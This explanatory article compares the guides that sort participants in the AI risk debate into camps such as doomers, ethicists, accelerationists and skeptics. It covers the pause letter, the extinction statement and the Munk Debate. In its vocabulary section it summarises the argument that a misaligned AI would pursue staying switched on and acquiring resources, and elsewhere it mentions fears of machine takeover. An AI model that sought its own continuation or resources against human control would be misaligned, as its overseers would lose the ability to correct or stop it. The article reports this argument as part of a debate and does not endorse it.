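# Maps of the AI risk debate: how explainers sort doomers, ethicists, accelerationists and skeptics

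## What is a map of AI factions, and why did so many appear from 2023?

A faction map is a guide, chart or quiz that sorts the people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) into named camps. Journalists, academics and bloggers began producing many of them in 2023, for readers who were new to the argument and found that experts disagreed about nearly everything, including what the argument was about. The most common camps are doomers, AI ethicists and accelerationists. Doomers (opponents often use the word as an insult) think advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity. AI ethicists are mainly concerned with harm that AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labor. Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster and with few restrictions. Some maps add capability skeptics, who doubt that AI is, or will soon be, as capable as its makers say.

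In the spring of 2023, readers met conflicting views of AI within weeks. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks paved the way for ChatGPT, left Google with a warning. He said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but "I think they soon may be". By the end of the month he had signed a public statement about human extinction. Meanwhile, two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), replied in *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers", such as hiring software that favors men. On 6 June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published almost 7,000 words telling everyone to calm down. He argued that companies should build AI as fast and as aggressively as they wish, according to Guzman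 (2023) in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*.

A faction map helps a reader sort people in the debate into groups such as doomers, ethicists and accelerationists, but the labels leave out parts of their views. Hinton is sorted as a doomer, yet he told the BBC that in the shorter term he expected far more benefit than risk from AI, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff".

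### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, but writers differ widely on how capable it must be. The BBC's report on Hinton used the term for systems that can learn a number of things within a set scope, and by that definition AGI was already emerging in ChatGPT. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a far stricter definition in its survey of experts, counting only AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who expect the same AI systems can therefore disagree about whether AGI is close.

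*Existential risk*, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A widely used definition, quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, also includes any outcome that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth could become. Some ethicists also use "existential" for threats to particular people or communities, according to the glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

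*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what people want, and also the research that aims to achieve this. People dispute whose wants count, and whether "want" refers to what people say or what they choose. The case for existential risk depends on this idea. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) presents the case in three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. Second, people can do so in the not-too-distant future. Third, unless its makers match its goals closely to human values, the machine may develop quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. On this account, almost any goal could make the machine dangerous, because staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve whatever it is trying to do. A person who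 rejects any one of the steps can stop worrying, so people who are not worried may have different reasons.

*AI safety* has the least stable meaning of these terms. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), an early guide to the factions, it used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and later came to include research on keeping powerful AI under control. Häggström distinguishes the field by its focus on existential risk. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes a researcher who claimed to do only alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes the concept that safety researchers think they are using from the one they apply in practice, which can include work on algorithmic bias.

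The field of *AI ethics* deals with risks from present-day systems: bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, and energy use. The name is awkward because duties to people not yet born are also a matter of ethics.

That idea is prominent in *effective altruism* (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. It began with causes like global poverty and later turned to the risk from advanced AI. Some of its members are longtermists, who give people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive now.

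*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, takes its name from effective altruism but opposes much of its program. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written as beff, he starts from thermodynamics. He argues that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, that life and intelligence are such arrangements, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence. He concludes that people should speed the process up and keep regulators from trying to steer it, with no special loyalty to biological life. Andreessen's essay also favors speed, but its case rests on patient AI tutors, new medicines and beating China rather than on physics.

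### The forms a map takes

The simplest kind of map is a prose list that gives each camp a heading and describes its argument, leading people and funding. ITPro Today's guide lists four camps, and Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) lists three. Unlike a picture, a list has room for history and motive. But the camps in a list don't have to be defined by their answers to the same question. ITPro Today's guide defines "AGI believers" by their enthusiasm, doomers by their forecast and ethicists largely by what they study, so one person could belong to several camps.

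A triangular map puts a pole, meaning a camp's most typical view, at each corner and places everyone else somewhere inside. This works well for showing that a person leans toward two camps. Its weakness is that each position amounts to three weights that add up to 100 percent, so nobody can move toward one corner without moving away from another. Someone who fully shares both the ethicists' alarm about bias and the doomers' alarm about extinction lands halfway along an edge, at the same point as someone who feels half as much of each.

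A line ranks everyone on a single question, usually p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects such figures from prominent scientists. These numbers are easy to compare, but they don't show the reasons behind them. A researcher who thinks superhuman AI is impossible and another who thinks it is coming and will be benign may both answer 1 percent, though they reject different steps of Häggström's argument. A line also has a middle, and a view placed there can look more reasonable than the views at the ends. In the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, Brendan McCord puts existential pessimism and accelerationism at the ends and offers his own "third way" as the mean between them.

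A quadrant chart uses two axes to divide a square into four fields, with a camp in each. If one axis shows how capable AI will become and the other how dangerous, the chart separates the two researchers who both answered 1 percent. But the chart maker decides where the dividing lines fall, so two people who nearly agree can end up in different camps. The four fields also suggest that there are four camps, even if nobody belongs in one of them.

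The distances between factions on a map also reflect the views of whoever draws it. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres asks readers to imagine a map five feet square, with accelerationism and EA about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Beff Jezos would probably put accelerationism and EA farther apart, since his notes single out the "anti-AGI factions" of EA as opponents.

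A scorecard is a table that records each person's answers to a set of questions, without sorting people into camps. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* made one for 22 AI authorities, asking whether large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can lead to AGI and whether AGI could bring catastrophe. The Decoder counted eight who believed the first and four who believed the second. This format keeps a person's answers separate, but hedged views have to be shortened to fit in a cell. The totals alone can't be used to find factions, because they don't show whether the four are among the eight.

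A quiz assigns the reader to a camp based on her answers. She may notice that she holds beliefs she had never considered together. But the quiz can only place her in a camp that its maker included, and she rarely sees how much each answer counted toward the result.

### The letter and the statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the general public began to discuss AI. Two short documents then made the experts' disagreement front-page news.

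The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the first letter on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Its demands included audits, watermarks and liability for harm, which many ethicists could support. Its first footnote listed "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critical paper on large language models by AI ethicists. Several of the researchers who wrote that paper attacked the letter anyway. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown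 Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence extinction statement. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, who included Hinton and Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta.

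Outsiders were baffled that the people racing to build the technology had signed a warning about it. A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that if the executives believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut their data centers and hand everything to national governments. The one-sentence warning proposed no policy, so people could sign it whether they wanted a pause, a licensing scheme or simply more safety research at their own company.

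### Ethics against safety

Reporters already had a story to explain the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told as a joke shortly before ChatGPT came out. In a talk that Häggström quotes, Aaronson said he had until recently thought the two terms were more or less synonyms, but then learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean fronts in Monty Python.

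Bristow and colleagues describe the story's two stereotypes in full, though they think the story is false. The stereotypical ethicist worries about inequality, bias and mistreated workers, and traces these problems to society. This ethicist dismisses the excitement over recent AI as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher believes the hype and worries about extinction, which they see as a technical problem. This researcher is motivated by EA and longtermism, and expects geopolitics and competition to limit developers' choices.

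They accept part of the contrast. They see the likelihood of AI escaping human control as one root of the disagreement. Safety researchers generally think such AI will eventually be possible, while ethicists put the chance at negligible or nil for the foreseeable future. This leads to disputes over urgency and money. They also find a difference in values, between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and attending first to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. But they reject the neat division into two, since the groups overlap, disagree internally and back many of the same policies.

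The most bitter dispute was over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk helps tech firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Häggström, who works mostly on safety, found that calls for the other camp to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He also notes that the distraction argument assumes the total attention paid to AI is fixed. If alarm about extinction makes people care more about AI in general, ethics may benefit too. Two preliminary studies he cites suggest this, though he calls neither conclusive. One found that AI ethics received more attention and resources in the rest of 2023, after the two public appeals. The other, an experiment, found that people gave more support to work on ethics problems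 if they had first been exposed to safety concerns.

Emily Bender, a linguist and another "Stochastic Parrots" author, disliked the story for a different reason. In a passage that OODA Loop reprints, she calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The word implies a group that was once united, whereas Roytburg and Miller describe two research communities that developed in relative isolation, with their own methods, institutions and intellectual ancestry.

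The two-camp story also had no room for Andreessen, who dismissed both the risk of extinction and the ethicists' worries about inequality. After OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* described the rival schools as doomers and accelerationists. That division included Andreessen but left out the ethicists, so a map that included everyone needed at least three camps.

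### Opinions, people and networks

Adding more camps to a map does not help much if it is unclear what the map sorts. It may sort opinions, people, or social networks and their funders, and many maps switch between these without notice.

Field's survey sorts answers to individual questions, but someone mapping people has to give each person a single position, even though a person holds many opinions at once. Hinton, for example, has said that superintelligent machines are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, that bias and discrimination still need to be confronted urgently, and that development should not stop. A mapmaker has to choose which of these opinions determines his position, or place him according to the people he associates with.

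A network map shows who funds, employs and introduces whom. ITPro Today's guide describes many such ties. The investor Peter Thiel gave $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leading doomer. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind, a lab whose stated mission was to build AGI. Musk invested in DeepMind, brought the idea of AGI to OpenAI's other founders, and made the largest donation to the institute that hosted the pause letter. These ties place doomers close to AGI builders, even though the two groups hold opposite views on whether anyone should build AGI. Torres's single inch is therefore easier to defend as a measure of shared origins than of agreement. Funding is also an unreliable guide to belief, since Thiel has distanced himself from the views of the institute he funded.

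Even careful researchers find it hard to separate communities, worldviews and research problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish the three and study only the problems, because the other two would require anthropological or sociological work. Comparing 3,550 papers, they found that ethics research focused on injustice and tangible harms, safety research on anticipated risks from AI capabilities, and both on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But before comparing the papers' ideas, they had to sort them by field, and they did so largely by network. They counted a paper as ethics if it had appeared at either of two conferences, and they drew 1,397 of the 1,780 safety papers from a list of labs and individual researchers.

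## Which camps do the best-known guides name?

The best-known guides divide the debate into three or four camps. All of them include doomers, though the name varies. The other camps differ because the guides sort people by different criteria, so people who share a camp in one guide can be in opposing camps in another.

### Two newspaper guides

The Washington Post published its guide in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, and ITPro Today carried it on 12 April. The guide divides what the Post calls Silicon Valley's "insular AI sector" into four camps: AI safety, AGI believers, doomers and ethicists.

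Much of the AI safety camp's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start. Crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried's fund was another major donor until his company collapsed. The Post cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers as a sign of the camp's reach. The researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that a failure to control AI could end humanity. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had support from four organizations with ties to effective altruism.

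AGI believers, chiefly at OpenAI and DeepMind, also care about safety but are extremely excited about building AGI. Among the doomers, Yudkowsky had just called in *Time* for a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced if necessary by American airstrikes on foreign data centers. The Post named Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, as a leading voice among the ethicists. The Post found the ethicists' influence hard to sum up, because Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter were laying off ethics staff but Gebru had spoken before the European Parliament.

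The line between safety researchers and doomers is the least clear on this map. The two groups share many beliefs, online forums and a funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave Yudkowsky's institute about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020. They differ in how sure they are that a sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life. Even the line between doomers and AGI believers is not entirely clear. Sam Altman of OpenAI tweeted that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for accelerating AGI.

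The Post's guide has no camp for national security or for people who want to abolish restrictions on AI. When it was published, Andreessen's essay was still two months away, and effective accelerationism was a Twitter movement less than a year old. Capability skeptics appear only among the ethicists, many of whom argued that the apocalypse story exaggerates what AI can do. The guide doesn't place Musk in a camp either, although it opens with his signature on the pause letter and mentions reports that he would soon launch his own AI lab.

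In September 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divided the debate differently in an essay for the *New York Times*, which Schneier also posted on Schneier on Security. They sort people first by vocabulary. Those who describe AI's dangers in terms of safety are doomsayers, those who speak of ethics or integrity are reformers, and those who speak of security or economic competition are warriors.

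The doomsayers include Hinton and Bengio. Schneier and Sanders call the whole group "the A.I. safety people", which merges two of the Post's camps. The reformers include Gebru, Safiya Umoja Noble and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. They point to hiring systems that give lower ratings to résumés that seem feminine, and to contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers. Warriors warn either that terrorists and criminals will get technologies of mass destruction or that the United States will lose an arms race to China. According to the essay, some warriors are sincere and others want money.

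The warriors matter most to the essay's main claim, that the quarrel is also about control and power. Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for rules that they said would protect the public from criminals and terrorists. Schneier and Sanders reason that the leading companies could afford to follow such rules but start-ups could not, so the rules would protect the companies that had asked for them. In Europe, large American companies lobbied to exempt their general-purpose AI from the tightest regulation. Talk of national defense also helps AI companies, because technology that the military needs usually escapes close oversight. Schneier and Sanders propose enforcing the kinds of rules that already limit corporate power and setting up a publicly directed AI project as a counterweight.

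This reading explains why a company might welcome one rule and fight another. It can't establish whether terrorists could build a weapon with AI's help, since a warning may be both profitable and true. The warriors camp also includes people who want opposite things. Altman and Zuckerberg are in it because they support regulation, while the investor Reid Hoffman is in it because he wants to speed AI up. Sorting people by vocabulary fails when someone uses the vocabulary of more than one camp. Altman had signed the extinction statement four months earlier, which should make him a doomsayer.

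### Sorting by degree of worry

*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is narrower than either newspaper guide because it deals only with existential risk ("x-risk"). Its author calls it "very oversimplified" and divides experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers.

Doomers here are nearly certain of disaster, often with a p(doom) above 95 percent. The author traces this confidence to a theory of intelligence in which humans have some core ability, a "secret sauce", that chimpanzees lack, and a machine either has it or doesn't. Developers might hit on it by accident. The machine would then become far more capable than people almost immediately, because it runs at digital speed and can copy itself. Current alignment methods would fail at that point, since they only work on machines without the secret sauce. Doomers conclude that people should stop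 the relevant research until someone has solved alignment completely. The author's examples are Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the safety company Conjecture.

Commenters soon questioned the theory as a test for doomers. One wrote that Leahy is so worried because he thinks there is no secret sauce left to find, and that more data and computing power will be enough. The author agreed that people usually become doomers in one of two ways, by believing the secret sauce theory or by believing that AGI is very close. Another commenter observed that many people find the theory reassuring because they expect a machine with the missing ingredient to be humanlike enough to do the right thing.

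That leaves the probability, which is a weak boundary. Worriers give estimates from under 0.1 percent to over 90 percent, and the author guesses that they include most people who work on AGI safety or policy. Their fears range from the collapse of democracy to a deliberate takeover by machines. They also favor contradictory policies. Some want to push ahead with AGI research because they think it is the only way to develop alignment tools, and others call that reckless.

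Dismissers think existential risk should play no part in policy. The author lists several possible reasons. AGI may be very far away, or it may arrive gradually enough for society to adjust. Alignment may turn out to be easy, as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, seems to believe. The proposed remedies may be worse than the problem. A few people don't mind AI taking over, which they regard as the natural evolution of intelligence.

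This map gives ethicists no camp of their own. It puts people who say that existential risk distracts from present harms under the objection to remedies, next to people who reject government intervention on principle. Gebru and Andreessen would both be dismissers, though she wants to slow the industry down and he wants governments to leave it alone. This grouping is reasonable enough for a post about one risk, since neither wants fear of extinction to guide policy, but it would badly mislead a newcomer who took it for a map of the whole AI debate.

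Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) propose a similar but more formal scheme in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, which sorts experts' predictions into dominance, extinction and replacement. The four work at Conjecture and ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Believers in dominance think that whoever first builds superintelligent AI will keep control of it and gain overwhelming military superiority. Believers in extinction largely agree about the speed and power of the technology, but expect humanity to lose control of it.

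Everyone else falls under "replacement", the view that AI will take over many human tasks without ending the economy, sovereign states or the human species. This category includes LeCun and Andreessen, people who predict nearly full unemployment, and people who worry about deepfakes and mass surveillance. It also includes Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because of their optimistic essays, though both predict dramatic progress within a few years. Amadori and colleagues concede that this is their most mixed category.

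Their dominance camp does improve on the warriors of Schneier and Sanders, because its members are easier to identify. One can ask people whether they expect the winner of an AI race to rule the world, but an outsider can only guess whether a warrior is motivated by patriotism or profit.

### Sorting by speed and regulation

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, is one of the warriors in Schneier and Sanders's essay. He later published his own map in *Superagency* (2025), written with the technology writer Greg Beato. The book's four camps are doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers.

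According to a review of *Superagency*, doomers believe that in the worst case superintelligent machines might destroy humanity. Gloomers think this fear distracts people from nearer risks such as job losses, disinformation and bias. Zoomers expect the gains from AI to far exceed the risks. Bloomers expect great progress too, but want developers to take care. The camps' preferred policies range from outright prohibition to limited constraints.

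Hoffman is a bloomer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (2025), he said he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than today's average family doctor, for under $5 an hour. He added that the suffering until it arrives "is all on us" for not building it faster. A zoomer would agree with all of this but disagree with him about what to do about risk. Hoffman wants companies to release products, watch what goes wrong and accept rules in response, as carmakers eventually had to with seat belts. He also wants them to have safety plans they can explain to the government, and he thought President Biden's executive order on AI was well made.

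Hoffman argues against doomers by considering all existential risks together. On the podcast Tech Stuff (2025), he granted that nobody can guarantee that AI won't produce killer robots. But humanity already faces nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids, and he argued that the total risk goes down if AI helps to stop pandemics and to spot asteroids in time. This holds only if AI removes more risk than it adds, which someone whose p(doom) is 95 percent would not accept, and Hoffman gave no figure for either.

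The gloomers are harder to pin down. When Hoffman describes them aloud, they are fatalists, who think competition between companies and countries makes AI inevitable and who expect breadlines and damage to democracy. Yet some of the ethicists in the Post's guide denied that the technology was inevitable. Gebru could be a gloomer by the review's definition and hardly by the spoken one. Other people's versions stray further:

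- Knowledge at Wharton mentions only "an inevitable march toward job loss and human displacement".
- In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, gloomers are "stocking their bunkers just in case", which sounds more like doomers.
- McKinsey, which borrowed the four names for a survey of employees, defined gloomers as people who think generative AI above all needs close monitoring and control. Plenty of safety researchers would agree.

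Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers all expect AI to change the world, but they disagree about whether that is good and what to do about it. None of the four camps fits someone who thinks AI will disappoint.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine the link between camps and regulation more closely in *The Stories We Govern By*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics. They distinguish existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars (roughly the ethicists of other maps) by how each group assesses the risks of AI. They then compare what one manifesto from each group says about the future, the winners and losers, the role of science, and how much choice people still have. The three texts are a statement of the problem by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR),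 which Gebru founded.

The three camps favor different kinds of governance. Yudkowsky's institute wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, with an "off switch", which would concentrate authority in experts and central bodies. Andreessen trusts markets and regards regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants research to start from the needs of communities, with pay for participants and the freedom to decide that nobody should build a given system. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that each group treats the future as more or less fixed unless the world adopts that group's remedy. They would rather have governments record the harm AI actually does, test policies on a small scale and revise them. This is close to Hoffman's method, but they put more weight on complaints and redress for the people harmed.

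They also look for the three outlooks in existing policy. They say critical scholarship informed the European Union's AI Act, and they see the American order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (2025) as accelerationist. Britain's AI Security Institute fits no single camp, since it studies catastrophic risks as well as bias and society's resilience.

These are resemblances between texts, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how the ideas reached policymakers. Their description of the critical scholars is also confusing, because it has the group favoring regulation but also suggesting that the harms run too deep for governance to help. This may be partly because they chose DAIR's document, which is mainly about how to do research and less about what governments should do.

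### Which poles recur

In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts stories in the American media, rather than people, into hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The blogger internetofbugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, lists accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and "Skeptics like me". Prospect named only doomers and accelerationists.

| Guide | Worried about extinction or loss of control | Worried mainly about present or near-term harm | Enthusiastic about AI | Other camps |
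|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITPro Today (Washington Post) | doomers; AI safety | AI ethicists | AGI believers | none |
| Schneier on Security | doomsayers | reformers | no separate camp | warriors |
| *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* | doomers; worriers | no separate camp | no separate camp | dismissers |
| *Superagency* | doomers | gloomers | zoomers; bloomers | none |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | existential risk proponents | critical AI scholars | accelerationists | none |
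| Amadori and colleagues | extinction | no separate camp | no separate camp | dominance; replacement |
| Morris | doom | no separate camp | hype | denial; normalcy |
| internetofbugs | doomers | skeptics | accelerationists; cheerleaders | none |
| Prospect | doomers | no separate camp | accelerationists | none |

Doomers appear in every row, but the criteria for the label vary. Schneier and Sanders count Hinton as a doomer because he warns of extinction, and Morris cites him as an influential voice of doom. Morris also reports that Hinton has put his p(doom) at 10, 20 or even 50 percent in different interviews. *Three camps* requires near certainty, so it would class him as a worrier. Readers who see a claim about what "doomers" believe may need to check whom the writer means.

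Only five of the nine guides include a camp for people concerned with present harm. Morris lists job loss, environmental damage and unequal effects on marginalized groups among the reasons for a negative view of AI. But her chart divides negative views into doom, for people who think AI is powerful and fast-moving, and denial, for people who think it is weak. An ethicist who doesn't expect extinction but thinks facial recognition works well enough to be dangerous in police hands fits neither category.

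Enthusiasts are more common, but their views vary widely. The Post's AGI believers care about safety, whereas the accelerationists in Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper reject regulation. Morris puts essays by both Amodei and Andreessen under hype. The only camps built around national power are the warriors of 2023 and the dominance doctrine of 2026. People who simply doubt AI's abilities rarely get their own camp. The guides put them among the Post's ethicists, among the dismissers and under replacement, alongside people who disagree with them about what AI can do.

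*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* describes three camps (boosters, doomers and realists). Lindmark counts eight "tribes", including separate ones for companies that build language models, businesses that adapt them and people who are good at using them.

### Why the number of camps varies

One explanation is that authors split the camp they know best, or the one they argue with, and merge the rest. Several maps fit this explanation well. *Three camps* and the paper by Amadori and colleagues both come from communities that take the risk of extinction seriously. Both carefully divide the people who expect extremely powerful AI and group nearly everyone else together. The Post set out to explain Silicon Valley, and three of its four camps belong to a single network of labs, donors and online forums.

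Hoffman also distinguishes his own camp, the bloomers, from the similar zoomers. He told Tech Stuff that a bloomer is "essentially an accelerationist", which suggests that the difference seems larger to people in those camps than to outsiders. The blogger internetofbugs does the opposite, dividing other people into three camps but putting the skeptics, whose argument the blogger considers "pretty straightforward", in one. The Prospect columnist names only the two schools he criticizes and gives no name to his own concern, which is bias in the texts used to train AI.

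Schneier and Sanders fit this pattern poorly. They know the reformers best and notice that some speak of ethics and others of integrity, but they still treat them as one camp. They also treat the doomsayers, whom they argue against, as one camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev disagree with all three of the groups they name and divide none of them. Morris names four narratives largely because she sorted them on a chart with four quadrants.

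The explanation is also too easy to satisfy, because the camp an author knows best and the camps she argues with may together include everyone, leaving no one to merge. Hoffman, for example, splits both the enthusiasts, whom he knows, and the critics, whom he is trying to persuade, and his map has no other groups.

The question an author wants to answer explains more of these groupings than familiarity does. Gebru and Andreessen belong in the same camp if the question is how much weight policy should give to extinction, but at opposite ends if it is how fast companies should build. Schneier and Sanders wanted to know who gains power, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a safety researcher puts the risk at 10 percent or 95. The Post was describing subcultures, so the difference between a cautious researcher at OpenAI and Yudkowsky justified a separate heading. Familiarity still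 matters, because people tend to ask the questions their own circle argues about.

If this is right, the same author should draw different lines when the question changes, and Hoffman and Beato do. *What Could Possibly Go Right*, by Griscom, reprints their book's introduction, where they review people's fears about AI, including extinction, catastrophic misuse by malicious people, mass unemployment, human obsolescence and a tiny elite that keeps all the benefits. They don't mention doomers or gloomers in that passage, and misuse would be hard to assign to either group. Hoffman is a bloomer, but when he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience how he would regulate AI, he put misuse by rogue states, terrorists and criminals first on his list.

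## Why say the debate has three sides instead of two?

In *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2023, Adam David Long argued that people expect the AI debate to have two sides because abortion, gun control and immigration are essentially two-sided issues. They then hear experts who seem to talk past each other. Long explains this by dividing the debate into three camps, any two of which may unite against the third, depending on the question.

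Long's doomers, such as Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, worry most that AI will end the world. His boosters, such as Andreessen, Hoffman and LeCun, worry most that panic and overregulation will stop AI from saving the world. The third camp, which he calls "realists" or "pragmatists", worries about what powerful people will do with AI. In *All of Adam David Long's Comments + Replies*, Long defended these names as the least bad he could find after a commenter complained that "realist" prejudges the issue.

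The realists are a mixed group. Gebru and the scholar Kate Crawford worry about the power of large technology companies, while Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about foreign enemies of the United States, notably China. Schneier and Sanders would have called the first two reformers and the other two warriors.

### Two against one

Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. Realists and boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now. Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing extremely fast and that something like AGI could arrive within a few years, which realists tend to regard as hype. Long insists these are not temporary alliances. Each camp keeps the same views throughout, and different pairs agree on different questions.

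Part of Long's claim is simple arithmetic, since three camps that disagree on a yes-or-no question must split two against one. The more informative part is that each camp is alone on some question. Suppose the three camps stood along a line from most to least worried, with the realists in the middle. A single cut could separate the doomers or the boosters from the other two camps, but never the realists. Yet the realists are alone in doubting that AGI is near. A single scale of worry therefore can't represent all three camps, and this is the best argument for saying that the debate has three sides.

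The alliances are less reliable when the question is about a particular law. Long expected doomers and realists to join forces against the boosters in an imagined debate on whether too much regulation is a bigger threat than too little. But when a commenter raised the possibility of cooperation, Long predicted that the two camps would split over the European Union's AI Act. Realists would welcome it as a start on problems like privacy, while doomers would object that it ignores the main risk. Boosters would object that it stifles innovation.

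Lind, one of Long's realists, has since taken the boosters' side on regulation in general. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), he argued that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate to deal with any threats from AI. He found the same position in posts by Donald Trump and by Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. But Khan also wrote that the government must pursue new efforts while enforcing the old laws.

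### The Munk Debate

Long's main example was a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who criticized the pause letter). Long thought LeCun and Mitchell each made strong arguments, but he found their arguments hard to fit together.

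Griffiths (2023), who moderated the debate, interviewed all four speakers beforehand. LeCun told him that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe, and that people can't solve it yet because they haven't invented the kind of AI that could match a human. He expected engineers to build such machines gradually, to give them no desire to dominate anyone, and to stop if they couldn't make them safe. He also expected that if criminals got hold of powerful AI, the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, would have AI more powerful than theirs.

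Mitchell doubted that AI would become so powerful. She said that current systems are tools with no desires of their own, and that language models lack the knowledge people gain from acting in the world. She thought AI could magnify disinformation and bias, and perhaps disrupt economies, but that society was resilient enough to keep these harms from threatening humanity's existence. The only existential scenario she found at all plausible was a malicious person using AI to destroy humanity, and she did not believe AI would provide an extremely powerful new way to do that.

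LeCun's argument relies on very powerful AI in the right hands to defend against criminals, while Mitchell's assumes that AI won't be powerful enough to make such a defense necessary. A listener who became convinced that superhuman machines were coming would have to abandon much of Mitchell's case but could keep all of LeCun's. The two also gave different reasons for not dwelling on extinction. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) includes a table of the speakers' views, which lists LeCun's reason as the loss of innovation and Mitchell's as the loss of attention to present risks. Bengio's and Tegmark's answers in the same table are almost identical.

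Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards, 64 percent supported it and 36 percent opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell won because Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. *Artificial Intelligence Debate* gives the swing as 3 percent and *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives it as 4, probably because of rounding.

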